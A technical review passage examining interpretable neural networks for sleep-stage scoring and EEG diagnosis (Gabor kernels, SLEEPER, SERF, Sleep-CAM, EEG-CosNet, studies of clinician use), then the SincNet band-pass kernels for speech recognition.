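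The eye kernels had more impact relative to the brain-wave kernels in N1 and REM than in other stages, as scorers would expect. But Niknazar and Mednick plot only the brain-wave kernels, so readers cannot check whether any eye kernel looks like a rapid or rolling eye movement.

Their accuracy tables allow a separate check, because they also trained versions of the network without the eye channel. If the network needed eye movements to find REM, these versions should have missed more of it. They did not:

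| Recordings | Signals | Share of REM found | Share of REM labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 from Sleep-EDF | Brain and eye | 91.0% | 80.5% |
| 20 from Sleep-EDF | Brain only | 92.0% | 76.2% |
| DREAMS | Brain and eye | 95.6% | 90.4% |
| DREAMS | Brain only | 95.7% | 86.4% |

Without the eye channel, the network found just as much REM but mislabeled more sleep epochs as REM. Eye signals therefore seem to have helped mainly by ruling out REM. This check is rough because the results vary widely between recordings and a retrained network can learn to get more information from the brain channel.

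### How much resemblance to expect by chance

Niknazar and Mednick write that some kernels "perfectly matched" well-known brain waves. They judged the match by eye from the waveforms and their frequency spectra, and did not use a similarity measure or compare the kernels with untrained ones. But every Gabor kernel is a smooth wave that swells and fades, and the frequency bands that sleep researchers have named cover most of the range below 18 Hz.

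A simple calculation gives an idea of what untrained kernels would look like. Suppose that 32 kernels have random frequencies, spread evenly between 0 and 35 Hz. This is the range that Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Multi-View Classification with Expert Knowledge Constraints*, allow for the kernels of a similar network. With the bands that Niknazar and Mednick use, the result is:

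| Band | Range | Expected number of kernels | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | 0.5–3 Hz | 2.3 | 91% |
| Theta | 3–7 Hz | 3.7 | 98% |
| Alpha | 8–13 Hz | 4.6 | 99% |
| Spindle | 15–18 Hz | 2.7 | 94% |

About 84% of such random sets would contain at least one delta, one theta and one spindle kernel, the three kinds that Niknazar and Mednick found. The true figure is somewhat lower because this calculation considers only frequency. A spindle also lasts at least half a second, and some kernels in the spindle band would be too short to look like one. Still, finding one kernel of each kind is weak evidence of learning.

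The number of slow-wave kernels is harder to explain by chance. Nine of the 32 were almost identical slow waves. A random set would have about three kernels below 3 Hz, and only about one set in a thousand would have nine. Training may have shifted the kernels to low frequencies, or they may have started near those frequencies and changed little. Seeing the kernels before training would distinguish these possibilities, but Niknazar and Mednick do not show them.

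Niknazar and Mednick could also have named the kernels differently. Kernels 4 and 23, which they call theta kernels, are centred on about 4 Hz, and at one point they describe the two as lying at the boundary between delta and theta. Sandhu, Koenig and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Explainable Sleep Stage Classification using Single-Channel Electroencephalogram*, place that boundary at exactly 4 Hz and use sawtooth waves, which range from 2 to 6 Hz, as the sign of REM. Kernel 4 is in the middle of that range, so its high impact in REM could come from sawtooth waves, theta waves or both.

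Similarly, Niknazar and Mednick interpret kernel 18 as a slow wave and the very slow kernel 25 as an eye or body movement. But kernel 18 lets through all low frequencies, and forehead electrodes pick up eye movements as well as brain waves, so it could respond to both. If kernels are named partly by the sleep stage in which they have impact, the agreement between names and stages is partly circular.

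Niknazar and Mednick put spindles at 15–18 Hz, but the AASM manual defines them as 11–16 Hz. Slow spindles, those below 13 Hz, are more common at the front of the head, according to the Sleep Foundation's *sleep spindles* page, and one of the two electrodes of the network's brain channel lies there. A Gabor kernel with a frequency of 15 Hz and a σ of 0.25 responds to a steady 13 Hz wave only about 4% as strongly as to a 15 Hz wave of the same height. A kernel at the frequency Niknazar and Mednick expected would therefore miss many of the spindles that scorers mark. They give no exact frequency for kernel 24, the spindle kernel. Three numbers define each kernel, so a table of 96 numbers would have let readers check all 32.

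Two of the patterns the layer was meant to capture, alpha waves and K-complexes, do not appear among the named kernels. The network may detect K-complexes with its slow-wave kernels, or it may combine several kernels in later layers. The lack of a K-complex kernel might help explain why the network recognised N2 least well, but Niknazar and Mednick did not test this.

They compared the Gabor kernels with the free kernels from their ablation and saw no recognisable waveforms in the free ones. This supports using Gabor functions to make kernels readable, but it is not evidence that the Gabor kernels match what human scorers look for.

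### A second network with Gabor kernels

Liang and colleagues trained another network with 32 Gabor kernels and the same impact score. The network processes one brain channel in two branches. One begins with the Gabor kernels, and the other uses a spectrogram, which shows the strength of each frequency over time. The network then combines the branches' outputs according to the certainty of each.

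Some of the earlier findings reappeared. Among the eight kernels with the highest impact, Liang and colleagues identify two as slow or delta waves and three as theta waves. The two slow kernels had the highest impact in N2 and N3, as before. But Liang and colleagues do not name a spindle kernel. The spectrogram may have supplied the information about spindles, making a kernel for them unnecessary. Or the spindle kernel in the first network may have been a product of that particular training run.

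The useless kernels reappeared, and Liang and colleagues' plots suggest how some of them arise. The weights of kernel 7 are around 10⁻⁵ and those of kernel 14 around 10⁻⁹, although the formula's envelope always peaks at 1. Training has probably moved the envelope's centre outside the two-second window, leaving only its tail inside. The kernel's scores are then close to zero whatever the input, and the gradients that could move the envelope back are tiny too. To reduce the number of near-copies, Liang and colleagues plan to add a penalty for kernels that resemble each other.

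They judged the resemblance to brain waves by eye too, using slightly different frequency bands. They count 3–8 Hz as theta, while Niknazar and Mednick use 3–7 Hz in one place and 3.5–7.5 Hz in another. More kernels will fit a wider band by chance.

Liang and colleagues also list results for Niknazar and Mednick's design on recordings with only 30 minutes of wakefulness on either side of sleep. The design reached 77.4% accuracy and a kappa of 0.68 on 78 people, using the brain channel alone. The original figures were 90.1% and 0.81, and reweighting them for the shorter recordings gave an estimated accuracy of 86.6%. The missing eye channel is unlikely to explain the difference, since removing it lowered Niknazar and Mednick's results by only one or two points. Researchers often tune a competitor's system less carefully than their own, and the reweighted estimate was probably too high. But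 the difference is still a reason to check whether the kernels from one successful training run are typical of the design.

### Limits of gradient-based importance

The impact score is meant to show how much the network relies on a kernel, but it depends on a gradient, which describes only the effect of a very small change. Suppose a later unit's output rises with the spindle kernel's score until both reach 1, and then stays at 1. When the kernel's score is 2, a small change in it has no effect on the output, so the gradient and the impact are both zero. But removing the kernel would lower the unit's output from 1 to 0.

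Near-identical kernels cause a different error. If nine copies of a kernel contribute equally, each has a ninth of the gradient that a single kernel would have, and squaring reduces its impact to 1/81 of the single kernel's. The low impact of six of the slow-wave kernels is therefore weak evidence that all six could be removed without harming the network's performance. Conversely, a kernel with a high impact may have a copy that could replace it.

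A kernel can have a high impact without affecting which stage the network chooses. The network chooses the stage with the highest output, so a kernel that raises all five outputs equally would have a high impact in every stage but leave the choice unchanged. Niknazar and Mednick report that the slow-wave kernels had a large effect in all stages, and part of that effect may be an equal rise in all the outputs. A better measure would use the difference between the outputs for the two most likely stages.

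Dropping the negative gradients hides evidence against a stage, which scorers often use. For instance, they distinguish REM from N2 partly by the absence of spindles and K-complexes. The eye-channel results suggest that the network used eye signals to rule out REM. Niknazar and Mednick acknowledge this limitation and propose including negative gradients in future work.

The impact also depends on the size of the waves. If a wave doubles in height and the gradient stays the same, the impact quadruples. Slow waves in N3 are among the largest waves in normal sleep, so slow-wave kernels would tend to have a high impact in N3 even if the weights in the later layers were random. The most expected finding in the table could therefore reflect the size of the waves in the recordings more than anything the network learned.

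Sandhu and colleagues provide recent evidence on importance measures of this type. They used a sleep network with free kernels and calculated how important each of the 3,000 samples in a sleep epoch was for the network's answer. They then compared these values with the strength of the frequency band that experts associate with the stage, such as 12–15 Hz for N2. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that importance always rose and fell with the band, and 0 would mean no relationship. These are the results for three of the five methods on Sleep-EDF:

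| Method | Wake | N1 | N2 | N3 | REM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

DeepLIFT, in the version they used, averages the gradients for a flat signal and for the recording, then multiplies the average by the recording. Of the five methods, it is the closest to Niknazar and Mednick's score. Integrated Gradients does the same with 50 steps between the flat signal and the recording, which makes it less sensitive to the flattening in the example of the later unit.

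All of the correlations are weak, and they vary considerably with the choice of method. In N3, the gradient alone barely correlates with the delta band, but the two methods that multiply by the signal do correlate with it. Sandhu and colleagues point out that this multiplication ties importance to the height of the waves, which also determines the strength of the band. Some of the correlation may therefore come from the calculation itself. They propose repeating the test on networks with randomised weights, but leave this to future work.

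The weak correlations do not prove that the methods fail, because the network may have used other features of the recording. Importance values can also switch between positive and negative within a single wave, while the strength of a band changes slowly, which lowers the correlation even when both point to the same spindle. Sandhu and colleagues also measured the importance of individual samples, whereas Niknazar and Mednick add up a kernel's effects over 30 seconds. Still, the weak correlations are a good reason not to treat a gradient-based score as a direct measurement of what a sleep network uses.

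They also tested patients with sleep apnoea, whose breathing stops repeatedly during the night. For N3, the Integrated Gradients correlation was 0.31 in the group with the fewest interruptions and 0.22 in the group with the most. Niknazar and Mednick's recordings all came from healthy people, so their kernels might be harder to interpret in the patients whose sleep doctors most need to score.

### Stronger tests

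An experimenter could directly test whether the network relies on kernel 24 by setting that kernel's scores to zero after training and checking whether the network detects less N2 sleep. The 15 test recordings contain 7,313 N2 epochs, so a drop of one percentage point in the share detected would be about 73 epochs. Setting a kernel to zero can also cause errors because the later layers never received such input in training. Swapping the kernel's scores between sleep epochs avoids much of this problem, because the values remain realistic but no longer correspond to the recorded signal. For the slow-wave kernels, the experimenter would have to remove the whole group. Niknazar and Mednick's own ablation cannot show what any one kernel contributes, because it replaced the entire Gabor layer.

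A second test is to train the network several times from different random starting values. Liang and colleagues' experiment does part of this, but with a different design, so differences between the two sets of kernels are hard to interpret. The most useful comparison would be whether kernels that start at different frequencies end up at the same ones, and whether removing those kernels has a similar effect. Counting how many networks have a spindle kernel would not be enough, because if 94% of random sets contain a kernel in the spindle band, ten random sets in a row would all contain one more than half the time.

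A researcher could test the match directly by comparing the kernels with waveforms that experts have marked. The DREAMS project, which supplied some of Niknazar and Mednick's recordings, also offers recordings in which experts marked individual spindles and K-complexes. If kernel 24 is a spindle detector, its scores should be clearly higher during marked spindles than at other times, and it should distinguish spindles from other activity better than the best of 32 untrained Gabor kernels. The same recordings could be used to test whether any kernel, or combination of kernels, detects K-complexes. Experts often disagree about where a spindle begins or whether a faint one counts, so the kernel's agreement with an expert should be compared with the agreement between two experts.

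Removing kernel 24 would also help explain the odd sentence about N1. If N1 detection stayed the same and N2 detection fell, the sentence would probably be a misprint. If N1 detection fell, the network would be using a spindle-shaped kernel to recognise a stage in which scorers do not expect spindles.

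## Putting the experts' rules at the decision instead of the first layer

Under the AASM manual, scorers mark N3 when slow waves fill more than 20% of a sleep epoch, or six seconds. A technician interviewed for *A Clinical Decision Support System for Sleep Staging Tasks* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2022) said that scorers usually count the waves by hand. A kernel shaped like a slow wave can detect each wave, but later layers have to count the waves and apply the threshold. In Niknazar and Mednick's network, those layers are not constrained to follow the scorers' rule, so someone who inspects the kernels cannot tell whether the network outputs N3 after two seconds of slow waves or twenty.

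Other researchers have made the decision readable instead of the first layer. SLEEPER and SERF end in a short decision tree whose tests are named after terms in the scoring manual, although the scores behind those names match the manual's definitions less closely than the names suggest. Sleep-CAM highlights the moments that led to a stage, and EEG-CosNet is small enough for a person to plot every weight. No published study has tested any of the four with clinicians. In the one sleep-staging study that compared AI with and without explanations, the explanations added little.

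### Scoring rules in a decision tree

The manual is often too vague to program. For example, it illustrates "low-amplitude, mixed-frequency" activity with pictures and sets no limit on the amplitude. In *SLEEPER*, Al-Hussaini, Xiao and colleagues (2019) therefore wrote 240 yes/no rules that cover several thresholds for each sign. The slow-wave rules check whether slow waves are present for more than 3, 6, 12 or 18 seconds of the sleep epoch, for each of three pairs of electrodes. The researchers then used a statistical test to select the 96 rules that best separated the stages.

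Separately, they trained a convolutional network with free kernels on six brain channels, two eye channels and one muscle channel. They removed its last layer, which left a list of 2,496 numbers for each sleep epoch, called its embedding. SLEEPER connects the rules to the embeddings in three steps:

1. For each rule, it adds up the embeddings of all training epochs that satisfy the rule. The sum is the rule's prototype.
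2. For a new sleep epoch, it calculates the cosine similarity between the epoch's embedding and each prototype. This is the sum of the products of their numbers, divided by the lengths of both lists as vectors. It is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common.
3. A decision tree, which is a branching series of yes/no tests, turns the 96 similarities into a stage.

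Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and the epochs (3, 1) and (1, 1) satisfied the slow-wave rule. Leaving aside a normalisation step, the prototype would be their sum, (4, 2). A new epoch (2, 1) would have a similarity of 1 to the prototype, and (0, 1) would have a similarity of 0.45.

Al-Hussaini and colleagues show a tree trained on ISRUC, a collection of recordings from 100 people with signs of sleep disorders. The tree first tests whether an epoch's similarity to the prototype "slow waves for more than 3 seconds, central electrodes" is at least 0.56. Of the training epochs that pass, 78% are N3, compared with 6% of those that fail. The next test uses the prototype for slow waves lasting more than 12 seconds at the frontal electrodes, and 96% of the epochs that pass both tests are N3. A scorer who compares the tree with the manual can see that it correctly uses slow waves to identify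 N3, but with prototypes for 3 and 12 seconds instead of the manual's 6.

None of the spindle rules were selected, although spindles are a main sign of N2. Al-Hussaini and colleagues suggest that spindles hidden in other stages made these rules less useful.

Al-Hussaini and Mitchell (2022), in *SERF*, replaced the yes/no rules with measured values, such as the amount of slow-wave activity or the strength of the alpha band. On ISRUC they used 78 of these. Their network's embedding has 512 numbers, and they used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients, to approximate it from the measurements:

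embedding ≈ f₁·t₁ + f₂·t₂ + … + f₇₈·t₇₈

Each f is a measurement, and each t is a list of 512 numbers that represents it in the embedding. To score a new sleep epoch for slow waves, SERF multiplies the epoch's embedding by the slow-wave list, number by number, and adds the products. One test in the published tree is whether this score is at least 0.01 at the central electrodes. N3 makes up 34% of the epochs that reach the test and 92% of those that pass it.

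### What the names in the tree refer to

Both systems are somewhat less accurate than the networks they are built on. These are the results on ISRUC, where each study held out about ten people for testing. Boosted trees combine many decision trees and are much harder to read than a single tree.

| Classifier and input | SLEEPER study | SERF study |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree on the experts' rules or measurements alone | 67.1% | 71.6% |
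| Boosted trees on the experts' rules or measurements alone | 69.3% | 77.4% |
| Decision tree on scores from the embedding | 78.5% | 80.5% |
| Boosted trees on scores from the embedding | 80.1% | 81.9% |
| Original network | 82.4% | 83.1% |

Two human experts agreed on 83.0% of the sleep epochs in SLEEPER's test recordings, with a kappa of 0.78. SLEEPER's decision tree had a kappa of 0.72, and SERF's had a kappa of 0.75. SLEEPER's tree found only 27% of N1 epochs. On Sleep-EDF, which has fewer channels, SERF's tree reached 81.2% and the original network reached 86.4%.

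A single decision tree is 9 to 11 points more accurate with the embedding than with the experts' criteria alone. The scores therefore contain information that the criteria lack or that a small tree cannot extract from them, so a score labelled "slow waves" does not measure slow waves.

In the two-number example, any epoch with the embedding (2, 1) has a similarity of 1 to the slow-wave prototype, whether or not it contains slow waves. The prototype reflects everything shared by the epochs used to build it, which may include muscle tone or the absence of eye movements. SERF has a similar problem. Suppose the list for slow waves is (1, 0) and the list for delta power is (0.8, 0.6). If an epoch has a delta power of 1 but no slow waves, perhaps because sweat has caused a slow drift in the signal, its embedding is (0.8, 0.6) and its slow-wave score is 0.8. SERF's embedding also draws on neighbouring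 sleep epochs, so a high score may come from slow waves outside the epoch.

The stage depends on these scores exactly as the tree shows, but a score may not measure what its name says. Al-Hussaini and colleagues could have checked this by counting how many epochs with a similarity of at least 0.56 contain more than three seconds of slow waves. They had already applied the three-second rule to the recordings, but they do not report the count.

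A designer who wants the names to be literally true can use the measurements alone. With boosted trees, this lowers SERF's score by 4.5 points on ISRUC but only 1.3 points on Sleep-EDF (from 82.3% to 81.0%).

### Sleep-CAM: highlighting the moments behind a stage

A scorer who doubts a label will usually want to look at the place in the recording that led to it. Horie, Ota and colleagues (2022), in *Automated sleep stage scoring employing a reasoning mechanism*, designed Sleep-CAM to show that place. Its kernels are free, but its last convolutional layer has just five of them, one per stage. They give every stage a score at every moment. The network averages each stage's scores over the sleep epoch and chooses the stage with the highest average, as in this invented example:

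| | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for N2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Score for N3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The network outputs N2 because of the third moment, which Sleep-CAM would highlight for the scorer. Niknazar and Mednick's impact score estimates importance from a gradient, whereas the values Sleep-CAM highlights are the ones the network averages.

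Averaging improved accuracy, although Horie and colleagues had expected the opposite because it discards the timing of the waves, which human scorers consider. Sleep-CAM agreed with the expert on 86.9% of sleep epochs in 109 overnight recordings (kappa 0.81), compared with 84.1% for a version with a fully connected layer in place of the averaging. They think the averaging helped because it leaves fewer weights to train and lets the network treat a wave the same way wherever it occurs.

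Horie and colleagues tested whether the highlights fall on the waves that scorers use. They took recordings from three healthy young adults in which an expert had marked seven kinds of wave or event. They ranked the moments within each sleep epoch by their score for the correct stage, then calculated how often the moments at each rank overlapped with a mark. Alpha waves in wakefulness, slow eye movements in N1, spindles in N2, delta waves in N3 and rapid eye movements in REM were more common among the high-scoring moments. K-complexes and arousals (brief shifts towards lighter sleep) were not. The researchers report the overlap in histograms, without an overall percentage.

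They attribute the missing K-complexes to their similarity to delta waves, which contain the same frequencies. A scorer tells the two apart partly by duration, which Sleep-CAM's structure is poorly suited to measure. Some high-scoring moments contained none of the marked waves, so the network also used signs that the expert had not marked. The check covered only sleep epochs that Sleep-CAM had staged correctly, so it does not show whether the highlights make sense when the network is wrong.

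Sandhu and colleagues had much less success with Grad-CAM, which extends this kind of highlighting to networks that do not end in an average. On Sleep-EDF, its rank correlation with the experts' frequency bands was at most 0.025 in any stage. They blame this partly on the coarseness of the maps, but that alone is unlikely to explain the result, because each of the 718 steps per sleep epoch covers only about 0.04 seconds and a spindle lasts at least half a second. The result may also differ from Sleep-CAM's because Sandhu and colleagues compared their maps with the strength of a whole band, while Horie and colleagues used waves marked by hand.

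Overlap shows a match but does not show that the network relies on what matches. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Only from Selected Evidence*, test reliance in a diagnostic network that first selects time segments and electrodes and then bases its answer on those alone. They blank out parts of a recording, starting with the highest-ranked, and measure how quickly the network's performance falls. They then start from a blank recording and restore the same parts in order. They also warn that a tidy-looking selection can be useless as an explanation if the network selects the same segments for every patient.

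### EEG-CosNet: a network readable from end to end

Sleep-CAM's highlights show where to look, but its earlier layers remain hard to read. Schirrmeister and Ball (2025), in *New avenues for understanding what deep networks learn from EEG*, built a network without any hidden layers of that kind. EEG-CosNet separates normal from pathological brain recordings, an easier kind of output to explain than five sleep stages. It processes two seconds of signal from 21 electrodes at 64 samples per second:

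1. It forms 64 weighted sums of the electrodes. A person can draw each set of weights as a map of the scalp.
2. It slides a one-second waveform along each sum and calculates the cosine similarity at every position, ignoring the sign.
3. It averages each of the 64 similarities over time.
4. It multiplies the averages by 64 final weights, adds the products and converts the total into a probability of pathology.

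Going by these sizes, the network has about 5,500 weights. Its waveforms are free kernels, so the network is readable because of the simple steps that follow them.

Cosine similarity also keeps a signal from scoring high just because it is large. With the kernel (−1, 2, −1), the large step 10, 20, 20 gets a higher ordinary score than the small peak 1, 3, 1, but its cosine similarity is lower, 0.14 against 0.49. However, the network then cannot use the overall size of a wave, which matters in this task because large slow waves are a sign of pathology.

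Schirrmeister and Ball obtained the weights by distillation, which means training a small network to imitate a larger one. They trained the small network, EEG-CosNet, on the larger network's probabilities, such as 0.8 for pathology, instead of the doctors' yes/no labels. The larger network, EEG-InvNet, consists of layers that can run backwards. For example, one layer may split its input into x₁ and x₂ and output y₁ = x₁ + f(x₂) and y₂ = x₂. Subtracting f(y₂) from y₁ then recovers x₁, however complicated f is. They produced a typical healthy signal and a typical pathological one by running the whole of EEG-InvNet backwards from its internal average for each class.

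EEG-CosNet, the readable network, was 82.6% accurate, 2.9 percentage points below EEG-InvNet's 85.5%, and the two gave the same answer in 88.8% of cases. Because there are only two possible answers, exactly one network is right whenever they disagree. If the accuracy and agreement figures come from the same test examples, EEG-CosNet therefore agreed with about 92% of the larger network's correct answers and 71% of its wrong ones. The rules from KBANN did much worse, reproducing only 10% of that network's errors on promoters, though two networks that choose between two answers will often make the same mistake by chance. EEG-CosNet would still be an unreliable guide to many of the larger network's errors, but this would not be a problem for a clinic that used EEG-CosNet itself for the diagnosis.

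The waveforms that counted towards "healthy" were mostly regular alpha and beta waves, and those that counted towards "pathological" were slower or less regular. Both fit earlier findings. EEG-InvNet's typical signals for the two classes also differed at frequencies below 0.5 Hz, which Schirrmeister and Ball had not expected. They retrained both networks on these frequencies alone and reached about 75% accuracy. Plots of the retrained EEG-CosNet linked activity at the front of the head with healthy recordings, and a direct comparison of the recordings confirmed the difference. Schirrmeister and Ball suggest that patients with poorer control of their eye muscles may move their eyes less. If so, the network's diagnoses of brain disease depend partly on eye movements, and a first layer limited to known brain waves might have hidden or prevented this.

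### What a clinician could check

| System | Pattern | Place in the signal | Rule that leads to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor-kernel network | Yes, as a waveform | Estimated from gradients | No |
| SLEEPER and SERF | By name only | No | Yes, as a decision tree |
| Sleep-CAM | No | Yes | Only the final averaging |
| EEG-CosNet | Yes, as a waveform and a scalp map | Yes, from the similarity at each moment | Yes, as a sum of 64 terms |

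Suppose sweat causes a slow drift in the signal and a network wrongly chooses N3. With Sleep-CAM, the scorer could see that the highlight is on the drift and dismiss it. With SLEEPER, the scorer would learn that a high slow-wave similarity led to N3, but would have to search the sleep epoch for the cause. The Gabor kernels would show that the network can detect slow waves, and the impact plot might point to the drift, but neither would show how much slow activity the network needed to choose N3. A network like EEG-CosNet could show all of this, but a sum of 64 terms is harder to compare with a scoring manual than a short tree.

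### Tests with clinicians

Hwang and colleagues tested explanations on sleep technicians, using a network from *TRIER* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2020) whose kernels are meant to resemble clinically meaningful waves. They showed the kernels to one technician, who found important waveforms mixed with noise and slow drift, so they cleaned the kernels by hand, for example by setting the weights on either side of a spindle to zero. The display used the cleaned kernels to draw boxes around spindles and K-complexes and to mark delta waves as blocks that technicians could count. Cleaning made the kernels easier to read, but if the network still used the originals for its predictions, the display no longer showed exactly what the network had detected.

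Nine other technicians scored short recordings with and without this help. The scores below are macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Comparison | Before | With AI and explanations | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without explanations, all technicians | 60.2 | 61.3 | 0.09 |
| AI without explanations, under five years' experience | 56.8 | 60.6 | 0.05 |
| AI without explanations, isolated sleep epochs | 46.6 | 50.3 | 0.03 |
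| No AI, all technicians | 43.2 | 68.0 | 0.004 |

Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the AI's predictions. The explanations may have helped less experienced technicians, but the groups were small. Technicians did not catch more of the AI's errors with explanations than without, perhaps because the display showed only signs of the stage the AI had chosen. A wrong N3 label, for example, came with marked delta waves. Still, one technician learned from the display that the AI mistook sweat artefacts for delta waves, and began to check for these artefacts.

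*Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger gain for a network that explains its answers by showing similar recordings from earlier patients. Eight medical professionals who were not experts in reading brain recordings classified seizures and related patterns. Their accuracy rose from 47% without AI to 71% with it. The researchers did not test the same predictions without the explanations, so the gain may come from the predictions alone.

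*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) provides the most favourable evidence for explanations. Eight sleep professionals marked arousals by hand, with help from an unexplained AI, and with help from a transparent AI. When they used the AI to review their own completed scoring, the transparent version improved their detection of arousals by a median of about 30% over the unexplained one. Most participants preferred having the AI's help from the start, which also took less time than reviewing. The explanations were DeepLIFT highlights, calculated after the AI's decision, and the transparent system could also display the AI's confidence and decision threshold. The study therefore does not show which part of the display helped, or whether readable kernels would help.

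Clinicians also disagree about how much they need explanations. Half of the ten technicians Hwang and colleagues interviewed said the lack of explanations was the main barrier to using AI. But *Human-Centered AI in Sleep Health Management*, a scoping review, found that clinicians' confidence depended mainly on scientific validation, regulatory approval and accuracy. In *An optimized framework for processing multicentric polysomnographic data incorporating expert human oversight*, three sleep technologists gave similar answers after using a system that flags uncertain parts of a recording. Two said it would have to become more accurate before it saved time or they trusted it.

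## Band-pass kernels for speech: SincNet

Speech engineers describe a voice by its frequencies. The vocal folds vibrate at the voice's pitch, which averages 133 Hz in men and 234 Hz in women. The mouth and throat strengthen certain higher frequencies, called formants, which differ from vowel to vowel. Speech recognisers have therefore long started with a filter bank, a fixed set of band-pass filters that measures how strong the sound is in each frequency band. In 2018, Mirco Ravanelli and Yoshua Bengio made the bands learnable. Each first-layer kernel in their network, SincNet, passes one band, and training sets only where that band begins and ends.

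SincNet made fewer errors than the same network with free kernels, and its kernels together emphasised the frequencies of pitch and formants. In later experiments, however, free kernels did as well or better in some networks, and many sinc kernels widened during training until they resembled nothing known in the inner ear.

### From two cut-off frequencies to a kernel

A low-pass filter keeps the frequencies below a cut-off and removes the rest. Subtracting a 400 Hz low-pass filter from a 600 Hz one leaves the band from 400 to 600 Hz. Ravanelli and Bengio (2018), in *Speaker Recognition from Raw Waveform with SincNet*, build every kernel this way. An ideal low-pass filter has the shape of a sinc function, sinc(x) = sin(x)/x, so the weight n samples from the kernel's centre is

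g(n) = 2f₂ · sinc(2πf₂n) − 2f₁ · sinc(2πf₁n)

Here f₁ and f₂ are the lower and upper cut-offs, as fractions of the sampling rate. At 16,000 samples per second, 400 Hz is 0.025 and 600 Hz is 0.0375, which gives these weights:

| Time from centre | 0 ms | 1 ms | 2 ms | 3 ms | 4 ms | 5 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.025 | −0.023 | 0.019 | −0.013 | 0.006 | 0 |

The weights change sign every millisecond, as a 500 Hz wave does, and shrink to zero at 5 ms. Loweimi, Bell and Renals (2019), in *On Learning Interpretable CNNs with Parametric Modulated Kernel-based Filters*, show by rewriting the formula that every sinc kernel is a wave at the middle frequency of its band multiplied by an envelope. Sinc kernels are therefore closely related to the Gabor kernels in the sleep network. The envelope first reaches zero 1/B seconds from its centre, where B is the bandwidth in hertz, so a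 narrow band needs a long kernel.

A perfectly sharp band would need an infinitely long kernel. Cutting the kernel short makes its response uneven inside the band and lets some sound through from outside. To reduce these effects, Ravanelli and Bengio multiply the weights by a Hamming window, 0.54 − 0.46 · cos(2πn/L), where L is the kernel's length and n now counts from its left end. The window is 1 in the middle and 0.08 at the ends. Other common windows worked about equally well.

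The cut-offs therefore describe the finished kernel only approximately. SincNet's kernels are 251 samples long, or about 16 ms. With a Hamming window, a kernel of that length passes a band at least 115 Hz wide (measured where the response falls to half its peak), however close together its cut-offs are. A kernel with cut-offs of 120 and 145 Hz would respond to most male voices, although someone reading the cut-offs might think it singled out a narrow range of them.

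The formula also has no adjustable gain. Ravanelli and Bengio leave the weighting of each kernel to the later layers, so the cut-offs alone do not show which bands matter for the network's output.

### How many numbers the formula saves

With 80 kernels of 100 samples each, a layer of free kernels has 80 × 100 = 8,000 weights, while a sinc layer has 80 × 2 = 160 trainable numbers. Doubling the kernel length raises the free layer's total to 16,000 and leaves the sinc layer's at 160. At the length used in the experiments, 251 samples, free kernels would have 20,080 weights.

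This saving is small for the whole network. SincNet also has two ordinary convolutional layers and three fully connected layers of 2,048 units above the kernels, and the connections among those three layers alone have more than eight million weights. Because the sinc formula barely changes the network's total size, any reduction in overfitting probably comes from restricting what the first layer can pass on.

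Designers of small devices still use the formula. *Tartar* (2026) describes a network that detects spoken keywords and has sinc kernels in its first layer. After training, the designers store the kernels as ordinary 8-bit weights, so the formula constrains learning but adds no computation to the finished network.

### Error rates on speakers and speech

Ravanelli and Bengio first tested SincNet on speaker recognition. Given 12–15 seconds of speech from each person, the network had to identify the speaker of a new sentence lasting 2–6 seconds. They used recordings from TIMIT (462 speakers) and LibriSpeech (2,484 speakers). In speaker verification, the system accepts or rejects a claimed identity, and its error rate is measured at the setting where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common.

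They added speech recognition in *Speech and Speaker Recognition from Raw Waveform with SincNet* (2018). On TIMIT the network had to recognise phones, the individual sounds of speech. On DIRHA, a collection recorded in a home with noise and echoes, it had to recognise words. These are the error rates in percent. MFCCs are a compact summary of filter-bank measurements:

| Input | Speaker, TIMIT | Speaker, LibriSpeech | Verification, LibriSpeech | Phones, TIMIT | Words, DIRHA |
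|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFCCs | 0.99 | 2.02 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Fixed filter bank | 0.86 | 1.55 | 0.60 | 18.3 | 40.1 |
| Waveform, free kernels | 1.65 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 18.1 | 40.1 |
| Waveform, sinc kernels | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 17.2 | 37.2 |

The two waveform networks differ only in their first layer, which makes this a cleaner comparison than most. The speech-recognition results are the most convincing. They are averages over five training runs with different random starting values, and the runs varied by only 0.15–0.2 points, much less than the 0.9- and 2.9-point gaps between sinc and free kernels.

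In speaker identification, sinc kernels halved the errors on TIMIT but hardly changed them on LibriSpeech. The TIMIT test has 1,386 sentences, three per speaker, so the error rates correspond to about 12 mistakes with sinc kernels and 23 with free ones. The fixed filter bank also gave about 12, so on this small collection, learning the bands brought no measurable gain over bands engineers chose in advance. On LibriSpeech, the fixed filter bank did clearly worse than both waveform networks, and SincNet trained faster, in 1,200 passes through the data instead of 1,800.

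All these tests used new sentences from the same collections. In *Robustness of raw waveform speaker embeddings under mismatched conditions*, Zhu, Cwitkowitz and Duan (2022) found that speaker recognition systems working from the waveform lose more accuracy when tested on a different collection than systems working from frequency measurements. One of their remedies keeps free kernels from overfitting irrelevant details of the recordings.

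### What the kernels show as a set

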